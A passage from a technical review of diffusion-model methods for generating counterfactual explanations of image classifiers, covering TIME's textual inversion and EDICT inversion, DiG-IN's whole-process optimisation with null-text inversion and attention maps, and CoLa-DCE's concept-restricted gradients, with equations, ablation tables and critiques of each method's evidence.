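LDCE and CLEAR need the target classifier's gradient, so they work only for someone who has its weights. Many users can only send a classifier an image and see its prediction. TIME, a Stable Diffusion method that Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2023, works without the gradient. It teaches the generator a new word for each class, using the images that the classifier assigns to that class. To explain a decision, it finds the noise from which the generator reproduces the photograph when given the word for the current class, then denoises that noise using the word for the target class.

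### Teaching the generator a new word

TIME learns its words by textual inversion. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed this technique so that people could put their own cat or a favourite toy into generated pictures. A text-to-image model splits a prompt into words or parts of words and looks up a vector for each. Textual inversion adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and adjusts only that word's vector $v$:

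$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\big\rVert^2$$

Here $c(v)$ is a neutral sentence that contains the new word, such as "a photo of X". The loss is the same one used to train the generator, but the denoiser and text encoder stay fixed, and the average runs over a small set of example images. Gal and colleagues used three to five images per concept, started from the vector of a rough description such as "cat", and ran 5,000 optimisation steps. Because more accurate reconstruction lowers the loss, the vector picks up fine details of the concept, such as the colour pattern on a particular teapot.

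TIME uses the technique twice. It first learns a context word from the classifier's whole training set, without labels, in the sentence "A [context] picture". This word captures how the images are composed. In CelebA HQ, the face dataset in the main experiments, every image is a portrait, whereas ImageNet photographs usually centre on an object. TIME then learns a word for each class in the sentence "A [context] image with a [class]", using only the images that the classifier assigns to that class. Jeanneret and colleagues used three vectors for each word and trained for 800 steps with 64 images per step.

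### Recovering the photograph exactly

LDCE adds random noise to the photograph, which destroys some of its details for good. TIME instead uses image inversion to look for the particular noise that leads back to the photograph. In principle one can find it by running the DDIM sampler backwards, because the sampler is deterministic. Each of its steps has the form

$$z_{t-1}=a_t\,z_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),$$

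where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers from the noise schedule. But solving for $z_t$ requires the denoiser's prediction at $z_t$, which is the unknown. The usual shortcut is to use the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead and accept a small error.

The reconstruction error is substantial with a prompt and strong guidance. *EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) inverted and reconstructed 5,000 photographs with 50-step DDIM. The mean squared error, on pixel values between −1 and 1, was 0.030 without captions and 0.420 with captions and full guidance.

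Their solution, EDICT, keeps two copies of the latent, $z$ and $\tilde z$, and updates each with a prediction made from the other:

$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde z_t,t,c),\qquad \tilde z_{t-1}=a_t\tilde z_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$$

Both updates can run backwards without any guessing:

$$\tilde z_t=\frac{\tilde z_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)}{a_t},\qquad z_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde z_t,t,c)}{a_t}$$

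The first equation needs only the two latents from the previous step. It yields $\tilde z_t$, which is what the second equation needs.

Over 50 steps the copies can drift apart and spoil the image, so EDICT mixes them after every denoising step:

$$z\leftarrow p\,z+(1-p)\,\tilde z,\qquad \tilde z\leftarrow p\,\tilde z+(1-p)\,z$$

The second update uses the new value of $z$. TIME sets $p$ to 0.93, as Wallace and colleagues did. Undoing this mixing during inversion widens the gap between the copies by a factor of $1/p^2$, or about 1.16, at each step. Over 35 steps that would magnify a rounding error about 160 times, so $p$ can't be much lower and EDICT calculates in double precision. EDICT also takes twice as long as DDIM, but its reconstruction error with captions was 0.015, the same as the autoencoder alone.

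A later paper on such solvers, *Rex* (2025), calls EDICT generally unsuitable in practice. The error of each step shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so taking more, smaller steps may not reduce the total error. This criticism concerns how accurately EDICT follows the generator's ideal path. EDICT still guarantees an exact return to the original photograph, but only under the same prompts. When TIME changes the prompt, nothing in EDICT limits the edit to the features that matter for the class.

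### From the source word to the target word

Jeanneret and colleagues first tried inverting under the source-class prompt and regenerating under the target-class prompt with ordinary classifier-free guidance. Many images proved hard to change. They therefore replaced the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the prompt for the source class:

$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{tgt}})-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{src}})$$

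The reason this helps becomes clearer when one writes the formula as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{tgt}})$ plus $w$ times the difference between the two predictions. By the same use of Bayes' rule as before, that difference is

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{tgt}})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{src}})\approx-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log\frac{p(c_{\text{tgt}}\mid z_t)}{p(c_{\text{src}}\mid z_t)}.$$

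The guidance therefore makes the image fit the target prompt better relative to the source prompt. Anything the two prompts share, such as the look of a portrait, largely cancels out. During inversion, the prompts swap places in the formula.

The inversion stops after $\tau$ of the 50 steps to preserve more of the photograph. TIME then passes the edited image to the classifier. If the class hasn't changed, TIME retries with a deeper inversion or stronger guidance. For smiles, it uses 25 steps with $w=3$, then 30 with $w=4$, 35 with $w=4$, and 35 with $w=6$. With these retries, TIME changed the predicted class of 97.1 per cent of the test images.

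### What the ablations show about each component

To measure the components separately, Jeanneret and colleagues edited 1,000 validation images from CelebA HQ for the smile attribute, with the number of steps and the guidance strength fixed. They first varied these two settings. Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by the face similarity:

| Inversion steps | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
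| 25 | 30.1%, 0.90 | 41.0%, 0.86 | 50.1%, 0.82 |
| 30 | 62.1%, 0.81 | 74.0%, 0.77 | 80.8%, 0.73 |
| 35 | 87.1%, 0.72 | 92.9%, 0.67 | 95.0%, 0.63 |

Raising either the guidance strength $w$ or the number of inversion steps flips more images but makes the face less similar to the original. If an edit fails, Jeanneret and colleagues advise raising the guidance strength first. The opposite order seems better for smiles in their results, where going from 25 steps with $w=5$ to 30 steps with $w=3$ raises the flip rate by 12 points and barely reduces similarity. However, using more inversion steps takes longer, while stronger guidance adds no running time.

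They then removed one component at a time, at 35 steps and $w=4$:

| Version | Flip rate | Face similarity | Correlation Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 92.9% | 0.673 | 3.03 |
| Generic description instead of context words | 73.9% | 0.748 | 2.41 |
| Ordinary guidance, with the empty prompt | 75.9% | 0.775 | 2.34 |
| Single instead of multiple vectors | 88.1% | 0.718 | 3.02 |

The context words and the source-class prompt each add 17 to 19 points to the flip rate. But the versions without them also change the face less, so part of the gain may come from a stronger edit. The complete method at 30 steps has a flip rate of 74.0 per cent, a face similarity of 0.771 and a Correlation Difference of 2.66. Ordinary guidance at 35 steps does about as well on the first two measures and slightly better on the third. Jeanneret and colleagues likewise conclude that the components give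 a similar result in fewer steps, which makes TIME faster. They saw little difference in the images, except for occasional artefacts when the context words were left out.

The formula suggests the same about the guidance. At a given latent, the predictions used for inversion and for regeneration differ by $1+2w$ times the gap between the two class prompts. If ordinary guidance uses the empty prompt in both directions, the factor is only $1+w$. At $w=4$ the factors are nine and five, so the two methods differ in guidance strength even when compared at equal $w$. The ablation shows that the source-class prompt is an efficient way to get more flips, but not whether those flips provide more information about the classifier.

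### Does TIME distil the classifier?

TIME uses the classifier only to sort images into training sets and, later, to check whether an edit succeeded. The classifier does not appear in the loss that trains the class words. Jeanneret and colleagues still describe the method as distillation, a term that normally means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. They argue that the class words transfer the classifier's knowledge into Stable Diffusion.

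A made-up example illustrates how little this may transfer. Two classifiers sort 10,000 portraits into old and young. Classifier A relies on wrinkles and classifier B on grey hair. Most people with one also have the other, so the classifiers agree on 9,800 portraits. Of the remaining 200, half show wrinkles without grey hair and half show grey hair without wrinkles. Each classifier puts 5,000 portraits in its "old" set, and 4,900 of them are the same. The losses for the word "old" are then

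$$L_A(v)=0.98\,L_{\text{shared}}(v)+0.02\,L_{\text{only A}}(v),\qquad L_B(v)=0.98\,L_{\text{shared}}(v)+0.02\,L_{\text{only B}}(v).$$

The image sets overlap so heavily that only about one image in a batch of 64 comes from the part that differs. The random choice of images and noise during training would probably change the vectors at least as much as the choice of classifier does. The sets for "young" overlap just as heavily, and the context word is identical because it doesn't depend on any classifier.

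Both versions of "old" therefore stand for wrinkles and grey hair together, and an edit of a young face adds both. A's prediction changes because of the wrinkles and B's because of the hair, and the final check succeeds in each case. Someone studying A would wrongly conclude that hair colour may matter to it, and could not detect the mistake from the picture.

The retries add only a little information about the classifier. Inversion and denoising are deterministic, so the schedule yields at most four edits of a photograph for given words, and the classifier determines only which of them, if any, TIME returns. A gradient-based method uses the classifier's gradients at every denoising step, and these can differ between A and B even on a photograph that both classify as young.

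The problem is probably worse in the experiments, because TIME sorts the images the classifier was trained on. An accurate classifier usually agrees with nearly all of its training labels, so the words should be close to those learned from the labels alone. One could test this by learning a second set of words from the labels, or from a different classifier, and comparing the edits. The published ablations do not include such a comparison. The high flip rate does not settle the question, because a realistic smile should change the prediction of any competent smile classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues criticize other work with text-to-image models for finding biases in datasets rather than what a model has learned, and much the same objection applies to TIME.

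Textual inversion is also not designed to find the features that separate two classes. It trains each class word to help reconstruct that class's images, and the loss does not reward differences from the other class. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a related weakness in a word learned for a specific concept by textual inversion with Stable Diffusion. When the word was used for recognition by comparing text and image features, it could not distinguish images of the concept from images of its broader category. TIME's guidance formula does contrast the two class words, but only after TIME has learned them separately.

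### When TIME can tell two classifiers apart

TIME can reveal a difference between two classifiers if that difference changes how they sort the images in a visible and systematic way. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people wear glasses, half of them old and half young, and classifier C calls everyone with glasses old but is otherwise right. A third of the people in C's "old" set and none in its "young" set wear glasses, compared with 20 per cent in both sets for an accurate classifier. The guidance formula amplifies differences between the two words, so an edit towards C's "old" would tend to add glasses, while an edit towards the accurate classifier's "old" would not.

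C still agrees with the accurate classifier on 9,000 portraits. If only 400 people wore glasses, again half of them old, the two would agree on 9,800, the same number as A and B. Glasses would appear in 7.7 per cent of the "old" set and in none of the "young" set, which may be too small a difference to show in a single edit. The method therefore works best for classifiers that make many similar mistakes.

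Biased labels can produce such mistakes. If annotators tended to mark people with glasses as old and the classifier learned to do the same, the words learned from its sorting will also associate glasses with age. But glasses and age may also go together in the photographs, for instance because most of the older people in the dataset wear glasses. The words will then include glasses even if the classifier ignores them, and TIME will wrongly indicate that the classifier is biased.

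One could reduce this risk by having the classifier sort a different collection of images, in which glasses and age vary independently. If glasses still ended up mostly in the "old" set, the classifier would have to be the cause. But this requires suspecting glasses beforehand, and counterfactuals are appealing partly because they can reveal features nobody thought to test.

### Black-box, but not without data

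Jeanneret and colleagues call TIME completely black-box because it doesn't need the classifier's architecture, weights or gradients. It can therefore explain systems that have no useful gradient, such as a decision tree or a set of hand-written rules. They also recommend it for medical data, since access to gradients can leak private information about the training images.

However, the tested version learns its words from the classifier's training images, which are far more sensitive than a gradient. Any sufficiently large set of images from the same domain would also work, since the classifier can label new images, but someone has to collect them. *FiRe* (2026) accordingly counts TIME among the methods that rely on additional conditioning or supervision beyond the target classifier.

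TIME also depends on Stable Diffusion being able to render the domain from a few learned words. It can do this for portraits, but on driving scenes TIME changes most of the image.

### Learning words from the classifier's answers

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 let the classifier's output determine the words directly. The closest to TIME is CASO, which Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization*, built for image editing rather than explanation. It also learns one embedding $e_a$ for each class $a$ while Stable Diffusion stays fixed, but the loss contains the classifier:

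$$\min_{e}\;\mathbb E\big[L\big(f(G(x,e_a)),a\big)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat z_0,z_0)\big]$$

Here $G(x,e_a)$ is the image $x$ edited with the embedding. The first term is low when the classifier assigns the edited image to class $a$, and the second penalises changes to the latent. To limit the compute needed for training, CASO adds random noise instead of inverting the image and gives the classifier the one-step estimate of the clean image. If the classifier is already trained, 100 to 200 images are enough.

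In the example of the portraits, this loss could separate A from B. Adding grey hair would not help satisfy A but would still be penalized for changing the image, so the word for A should mainly capture wrinkles. However, CASO needs the classifier's gradient again. Chang and colleagues also found that an embedding for "cat", learned with a classifier of dogs and cats, can edit images of other subjects. This is useful for editing but is a reason for caution when explaining the classifier, which has learned nothing about those other subjects, so much of what the edit shows must come from the generator.

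*DEXTER* (2025) produces ordinary words instead of unreadable vectors. BERT, a language model, fills the gaps in a fixed sentence, and Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into images. DEXTER optimises an input to BERT so that the images activate the target class more strongly. This too requires gradients, which pass from the classifier through the image generator to the language model. DEXTER also describes the class as a whole instead of editing a given photograph.

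Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, pursue the same goal with nothing but the classifier's output probabilities. Their method needs no training images either. In each round, a diffusion model generates an image from a prompt and the classifier returns a score $s_t$ for the target class. UNBOX compares the score with a moving average $\bar s_{t-1}$ of earlier scores and with a high target value $s_{\text{high}}$:

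$$T_t=s_t-\bar s_{t-1},\qquad I_t=\max(0,\,s_{\text{high}}-s_t)$$

$T_t$ indicates whether the prompt is improving, and $I_t$ indicates how large the next change should be. The program turns both numbers into short written instructions. One language model uses these instructions to suggest changes to the prompt, and a second rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. UNBOX also stores the best prompts and their most effective words, because otherwise the search tends to lose good ideas or repeat itself. The search produces a ranked list of words for the class.

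Unlike TIME's sorting, this procedure tests the classifier on images that may combine features in unusual ways. A young face with grey hair would get a high score for "old" from B and a low one from A, but the search only reveals this difference if it tries such a prompt. An ordinary description of an old person, with wrinkles and grey hair, already gets a high score from both, and maximising the score doesn't require removing the unnecessary words.

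Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, remove features one by one instead. They consider textual inversion a substantial burden in training and tuning, and their method, DeX, needs neither learned words nor an image generator. It explains why a classifier considers a photograph private. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "license". DeX then subtracts a tag, or a combination of up to three, from the image's embedding $x$:

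$$\hat x=x-\frac{E_T(\text{tag})-E_T(\text{neutral})}{\lVert E_T(\text{tag})-E_T(\text{neutral})\rVert}$$

$E_T$ is a text encoder that shares its embedding space with the image encoder, and "neutral" is a phrase such as "a photo of object". If the classifier no longer labels $\hat x$ private, the tag is a possible explanation. DeX selects up to three successful tags that differ from one another and balance a confident change of class against closeness to the original.

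Removing "grey hair" and "wrinkles" separately would distinguish A from B at once, if each subtraction affects only the intended feature. Baia and Cavallaro found that it mostly does, although subtracting "baby" also weakened "one year old". The method works only for classifiers that take such embeddings as input, which excludes the ordinary image classifiers that TIME can explain. It also produces no edited picture, so a user learns that "license" mattered but cannot see what about the license made the difference.

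## How is the whole generation process optimised against a classifier?

LDCE and CLEAR correct the latent once at each denoising step and never revise an earlier step, so if an early correction is poor, the later steps have to start from its result. Another approach is to generate the complete image, pass it to the classifier, and use the gradient to change the generator's starting inputs. *Analyzing and Explaining Image Classifiers via Diffusion Guidance* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) introduced a framework that does this with Stable Diffusion, and the revised version, *DiG-IN* (2024), gave the framework its name. The framework requires no training and works with any classifier that has a gradient.

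### The image as a function of its inputs

The DDIM sampler adds no randomness of its own, so the starting noise $z_T$ and the text embeddings completely determine the image. Let $C_t$ be the prompt embedding at step $t$ and $\varnothing_t$ the embedding used for the empty prompt, also called the null text. A generator normally uses the same two embeddings at every step, but DiG-IN allows a different pair for each. Let $u$ stand for all these inputs together, meaning the starting noise and both sequences of embeddings, and let $z_0(u)$ be the clean latent that the sampler produces from them. DiG-IN searches for the inputs whose image has the lowest loss:

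$$\min_{u}\;L\big(D(z_0(u))\big)$$

The loss $L$ can be any differentiable function of an image. For counterfactuals it includes the target classifier's confidence in the target class. With other losses, the same framework finds images on which two classifiers disagree or shows what a single neuron responds to.

Most of the numbers that can be optimised are in the text embeddings. The starting noise for a 512 by 512 image consists of 16,384 numbers, while one prompt embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in total. DiG-IN's counterfactuals use 20 denoising steps with two embeddings per step, so the embeddings contain about 2.4 million numbers, 144 times as many as the noise.

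The gradient reaches all of them by the chain rule. Each DDIM step has the form $z_{t-1}=a_tz_t+b_t\hat\epsilon_t$, where $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the prediction with classifier-free guidance of strength $w$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_t$, then

$$g_t=a_t\,g_{t-1}+b_t\Big(\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon_t}{\partial z_t}\Big)^{\!\top}g_{t-1},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_t}=(1+w)\,b_t\Big(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C_t)}{\partial C_t}\Big)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}.$$

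The term $a_t\,g_{t-1}$ carries the gradient directly from one step to the next, so it reaches the noisiest steps without passing through every denoiser. The formula for $\varnothing_t$ is the same as for $C_t$, with $-w$ in place of $1+w$. After each backward pass, the standard optimiser Adam updates all the inputs and the sampler generates the image again. Each counterfactual takes 20 of these rounds.

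### Saving memory by repeating work

Computing these gradients requires the denoiser's intermediate activations, and storing them for all 20 steps would exceed the memory of a graphics card. DiG-IN therefore uses gradient checkpointing, which computes the exact gradient while holding only one step's activations at a time. During generation, the program saves only the latent at the start of each step, which takes 64 kilobytes per step. It then works backwards through the steps. For each one, it reruns the step from the saved latent, stores the activations, computes the gradient, and discards the activations before moving to the preceding one.

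Augustin and colleagues do not report DiG-IN's time or memory per image, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the computation. Each of the 20 denoising steps runs the denoiser twice, so one round of optimisation takes 40 forward runs, 40 repeated forward runs and 40 backward passes. Twenty rounds add up to 2,400 passes, not counting the inversion of the photograph. LDCE needs 382 forward runs in total, plus one or two backward passes at each of its 191 steps, on a latent with a quarter as many entries. DiG-IN therefore probably takes more than ten times as much computation per image. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation is a drawback and suggest using a distilled generator, which needs only one to eight denoising steps.

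### Recovering the photograph with null-text inversion

DiG-IN's counterfactual method, universal visual counterfactual explanation (UVCE), first looks for generator inputs that reproduce the original photograph. This requires a caption, which the vision-language model OpenFlamingo writes in the form "an image of a koala hanging on a tree". The researchers captioned fewer than 30 images by hand as examples for it. Captions that gave only the class name led to worse reconstructions, and the generator sometimes linked the class name to parts of the background that the caption did not mention.

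The method then recovers the photograph by null-text inversion, a technique from image editing. Ordinary DDIM inversion runs the sampler backwards and records a path of latents $z^*_1,\dots,z^*_T$. With classifier-free guidance on, the forward path drifts from the recorded one because guidance amplifies the inversion's errors (*Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*, 2026). Null-text inversion solves this problem by adjusting the null text while keeping DDIM, whereas EDICT uses a different sampler.

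*Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) sets out the algorithm. The first pass records the path without extra guidance. The second starts at $z^*_T$ with strong guidance and solves a small problem at each step:

$$\varnothing_t=\arg\min_{\varnothing}\;\big\lVert z^*_{t-1}-\mathrm{DDIM}(\hat z_t,\,\hat C,\,\varnothing)\big\rVert$$

Here $\hat C$ is the embedding of the caption and $\hat z_t$ is the current latent in the second pass. A few gradient steps on the null-text embedding bring the next latent close to the recorded one. The optimised embedding then serves as the starting point for the optimisation at the next step. Together, the starting noise and the resulting sequence of null-text embeddings reproduce the photograph almost exactly.

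*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) shows that the optimised null text is approximately the caption's own embedding $\hat C$, and uses $\hat C$ directly to avoid the optimisation. This works because, when $\varnothing_t=\hat C$, the guidance formula $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\hat C)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\hat C)$ reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\hat C)$, so the guidance has no effect and cannot push the latent off the recorded path.

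Next, UVCE replaces the original class name in the caption with the target's and leaves the null text unchanged. Because the null text approximates the old caption, guidance now contrasts the new caption with the old one. TIME's formula makes the same contrast with learned words. UVCE therefore starts from something close to a TIME edit with ordinary class names, although the two methods then use the classifier very differently.

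### Preserving the layout with attention maps

Changing a single word in a prompt often changes the entire picture, including the background. UVCE limits this with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which makes use of the way the denoiser reads text. In its cross-attention layers, the denoiser turns the image features at each position into a query and each token of the prompt, a word or part of one, into a key and a value. With these as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key, the layer computes

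$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big),\qquad \text{output}=M\,V.$$

The entry $M_{jk}$ determines how strongly token $k$ influences position $j$. In a picture of a koala in a tree, the column for "koala" has large entries at the positions where the koala appears. So the map $M$ describes the layout, and $V$ contains what the words contribute.

UVCE stores the maps $\hat M$ while it reproduces the original photograph. When it generates the edited image, it computes $\hat M\,V$ with the values $V$ from the new caption, so the new animal appears where the old one was. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the maps for only part of the denoising process, since the early steps determine most of the structure. If the two class names have different numbers of words, UVCE compares the words' embeddings and builds each new column as a weighted average of the old ones.

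*Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) also combines null-text inversion with replaced attention maps. In its experiments, ordinary DDIM inversion produced the requested edits too, so changing an object does not require accurate inversion. However, a counterfactual also has to preserve the rest of the photograph.

UVCE also uses these maps to locate the object. It averages the maps for the original class name over the first half of the denoising process, at a resolution of 16 by 16, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. This is too coarse to use as a mask, so UVCE picks five random points in the highlighted area and passes them to HQ-SAM, a segmentation model that outlines the object at those points. UVCE then smooths the outline to produce the pixel mask $S_{\mathrm{PX}}$, which is close to 1 on the object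 and 0 elsewhere. A smaller copy, $S_{\mathrm{VAE}}$, is the mask for the latent.

### What the loss leaves free

With these starting values, the optimisation minimises the complete loss

$$-\log p_f\big(y'\mid D(z_0)\big)+w_{\mathrm{VAE}}\big\lVert(1-S_{\mathrm{VAE}})\odot(z_0-E(x))\big\rVert_2^2+w_{\mathrm{PX}}\big\lVert(1-S_{\mathrm{PX}})\odot(D(z_0)-x)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z_0$ depends on all the inputs as before and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term raises the target classifier's confidence in the target class. The other two penalise changes to the background, once in the latent and once in the pixels. Augustin and colleagues used the same weights for every dataset, whereas LDCE's settings differ from one dataset to the next.

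To guard against adversarial perturbations, they also averaged the classification loss over 16 randomly cropped and slightly noisy copies of the image. In an example that turns a house finch into a goldfinch, the classifier's gradient for the plain image was noisy and not centred on the bird, but averaging concentrated it on the bird. They found that the diffusion model also steered the changes towards meaningful ones, though they support this with pictures, not a measurement.

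The factor $1-S$ removes the distance penalty inside the mask, so UVCE can recolour or reshape an object, which an ordinary distance term would discourage. But nothing in the loss then keeps changes to the object small. Suppose that the new class name makes the generator add both wrinkles and grey hair to a portrait, but the classifier responds only to the wrinkles. If the grey hair lies inside the mask, it incurs no distance penalty, so optimising the loss need not remove it.

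The classification term becomes weaker as the classifier grows more confident in the target class. Its derivative with respect to that class's raw score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence, so at a confidence of 0.99 its magnitude is about a hundredth of what it was near zero. If swapping the caption is enough to make the classifier confident in the target class, the classifier therefore has little influence on the final image.

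If a classifier recognises a class mainly by its usual background, the most revealing edit would change that background, but the loss penalises changes outside the mask. To examine such spurious features, DiG-IN has a separate procedure that maximises or minimises a chosen neuron's activation and reverses the mask, so that the background can change while the object stays the same.

### The user study against DVCE

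Augustin and colleagues compared UVCE with DVCE in a user study. Two of the three, Augustin and Hein, had also helped develop DVCE. The team randomly drew 30 pairs of original and target classes from more than 3,000 counterfactuals between similar ImageNet classes. For each pair, participants saw the original photograph, four training images of the target class, and one counterfactual from each method, labelled A and B in random order. The participants were 30 unpaid volunteers who had not seen the images before, and each rated between one and 30 cases.

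| Participants' judgement | DVCE | UVCE |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Mainly the class object changed | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better counterfactual overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

Participants rated the two as equally good in the remaining 22.5 per cent of comparisons. The advantage is large, and the random order and labels make a bias towards the newer method unlikely.

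However, the study does not isolate the effect of optimising the whole process. UVCE uses Stable Diffusion, while DVCE uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, so the generator may account for part of the gain in realism. The mask should also help with the question about the class object, since it protects everything else. A comparison with LDCE, which uses Stable Diffusion with one-pass guidance, would have been more informative.

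The researchers excluded cases in which either method reached a confidence below 0.8 in the target class, so the results cover only successful edits and do not show how often each method changes the classifier's prediction. Participants also could not judge whether an edit matched the classifier's reasons. If a classifier recognised a dog breed by its collar, an accurate counterfactual might add only a collar, and participants would probably mark it down for lacking meaningful features of the breed.

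Other examples provide some evidence that the target classifier affects the result. The researchers used four different ImageNet classifiers to guide edits of the same photographs, and the resulting images visibly differed. By contrast, DVCE's images hardly changed when Schrodi and colleagues removed the target classifier. But the random crops also vary between runs, so measuring how much of the difference comes from the classifiers would require repeated runs with a single classifier.

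Other examples start from misclassified photographs and use the correct class as the target. The caption already contains the correct name, so there is no name to swap and the optimisation has to produce the edit. It still generated meaningful images with high confidence.

### One pass or many

*DocVCE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers of document images, describes one-pass guidance, in which the classifier's gradient at each step shifts the mean that the generator predicts for the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler settles the overall shapes in the early, high-noise steps, when the classifier must judge either a noisy image or a blurry estimate of the final one. In DiG-IN, the classifier receives the finished image, and its gradient can change the early steps in the next round. This should help most with edits that alter an object's geometry. In the published examples, UVCE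 turns a church into a mosque and produces a coherent convertible, while DVCE sometimes adds features of the target class without forming a complete object.

DOODL, an image generation method introduced in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), also optimises against the finished image, but uses an invertible diffusion process to save memory. It outperformed one-step classifier guidance on both computed metrics and human ratings, which is independent evidence that working with the finished image helps. DOODL optimises only the latents, so this benefit does not depend on changing the text embeddings.

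Changing the embeddings makes the search more flexible but harder to interpret. After optimisation, $C_t$ differs from step to step and no longer corresponds to any written prompt, so a user cannot read it to find out which changes affected the classifier's output. Nothing in the loss keeps it near embeddings that real text could produce. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* reports worse results when its inversion optimised text and null conditions together. That experiment involved artistic styles and no classifier, but it suggests that a more flexible search does not automatically produce better edits.

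UVCE's search lasts only 20 rounds, which limits how much it can change the embeddings and the starting noise. Adam changes each number by at most roughly its step size in each round. With step sizes of 0.01 for the embeddings and 0.001 for the noise, an embedding entry can move by about 0.2 in total and a noise entry by about 0.02. Noise entries typically have a size of about 1, so the noise hardly changes, and most of the edit probably comes from the changes to the embeddings.

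Because the search is short, its result also depends on where it starts. When the target was the Clumber spaniel, Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a dog and drew a person instead. The optimisation restored the background but not the dog, and the classifier's confidence reached only 0.03. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the embedding of "Clumber" was too far from one that would produce the breed. A longer search might reach such an embedding, but it would take more computation and have more opportunity to find embeddings that raise the classifier's confidence without producing a recognisable Clumber spaniel.

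## Can the changes be named as concepts?

A counterfactual usually changes several things at once, so the viewer has to guess which of them mattered to the classifier. Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, give the example of a hen that becomes a cock. The head, feathers, colour and even the floor may all change slightly, and any of these changes could have flipped the class. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* makes the same criticism of methods that edit an image as a whole.

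Limiting the edit to one region makes the changes slightly easier to name. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) starts from a photograph of a jay and changes the classifier's answer to "bulbul" by editing either of two regions. An unrestricted edit may therefore combine several changes that would each have been enough. But a region, like a saliency map, only shows where to look and doesn't identify which features there mattered.

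Several methods try to describe the edit through concepts, which are features that a person can recognise, such as a comb or a beard. CoLa-DCE, by Motzkus and colleagues, looks for concepts inside the target classifier. Other methods start from a list of words and test how each word affects the classifier's output.

### Concepts from the classifier's own channels

A layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image, and CoLa-DCE treats every channel of a chosen layer as a concept. To find the ones that matter for a photograph, it computes the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the layer's output. Let $G_{j,p}$ be this gradient for channel $j$ at position $p$. CoLa-DCE adds it up over all positions and selects the $k$ channels with the largest totals in absolute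 value:

$$s_j=\Big|\sum_p G_{j,p}\Big|$$

CoLa-DCE sums a channel's gradients before taking the absolute value, so opposite gradients cancel. If a channel's gradient is 3 at the hen's head, −3 on the floor and zero elsewhere, $s_j$ is zero. CoLa-DCE then drops the channel, although the classifier is sensitive to it in both places.

The LDCE algorithm then runs with one change. On its way back from the class score to the latent, the classifier's gradient passes through the chosen layer, where CoLa-DCE sets it to zero outside the selected set $K$:

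$$\tilde G_{j,p}=\begin{cases}G_{j,p}&\text{if }j\in K\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Only the selected channels can now steer the edit. The selection stays fixed because choosing again at every step would let the concepts change. An optional spatial mask also removes the gradient wherever it falls below a threshold. For the hen, the mask keeps changes to the comb near the head.

The channels are numbered but not named, so the viewer has to name the concept each one represents. To show what a channel responds to, CoLa-DCE displays reference images that are typical of it, next to a map of where the concept applies in the photograph. In one example, the classifier mistook a brambling for a junco, another small bird. From the channels and the edited image, Motzkus and colleagues concluded that the photograph lacked the orange chest and grey-blue head that the classifier needed to recognise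 a brambling.

The ImageNet experiments used the same kind of dataset-specific latent diffusion model as LDCE-cls, which takes class labels instead of text. The paper also lists miniSD, a small version of Stable Diffusion, presumably for its few examples with pets and flowers.

### What the restriction costs

CoLa-DCE also changes how the target class is chosen. LDCE takes a related class from WordNet. CoLa-DCE searches a set of reference images for the one that looks most similar to the classifier internally but receives a different class, and uses that class as the target. These "near-miss" targets are easier to reach, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns, which use the same targets. Each cell gives the flip rate, followed by the FID:

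| Classifier | LDCE, WordNet target | LDCE, near-miss target | CoLa-DCE, 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.1%, 55.5 | 95.6%, 45.6 | 82.1%, 44.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.6%, 55.9 | 95.7%, 46.3 | 84.6%, 44.9 |
| Vision transformer | 83.3%, 59.5 | 91.7%, 53.2 | 84.7%, 53.2 |

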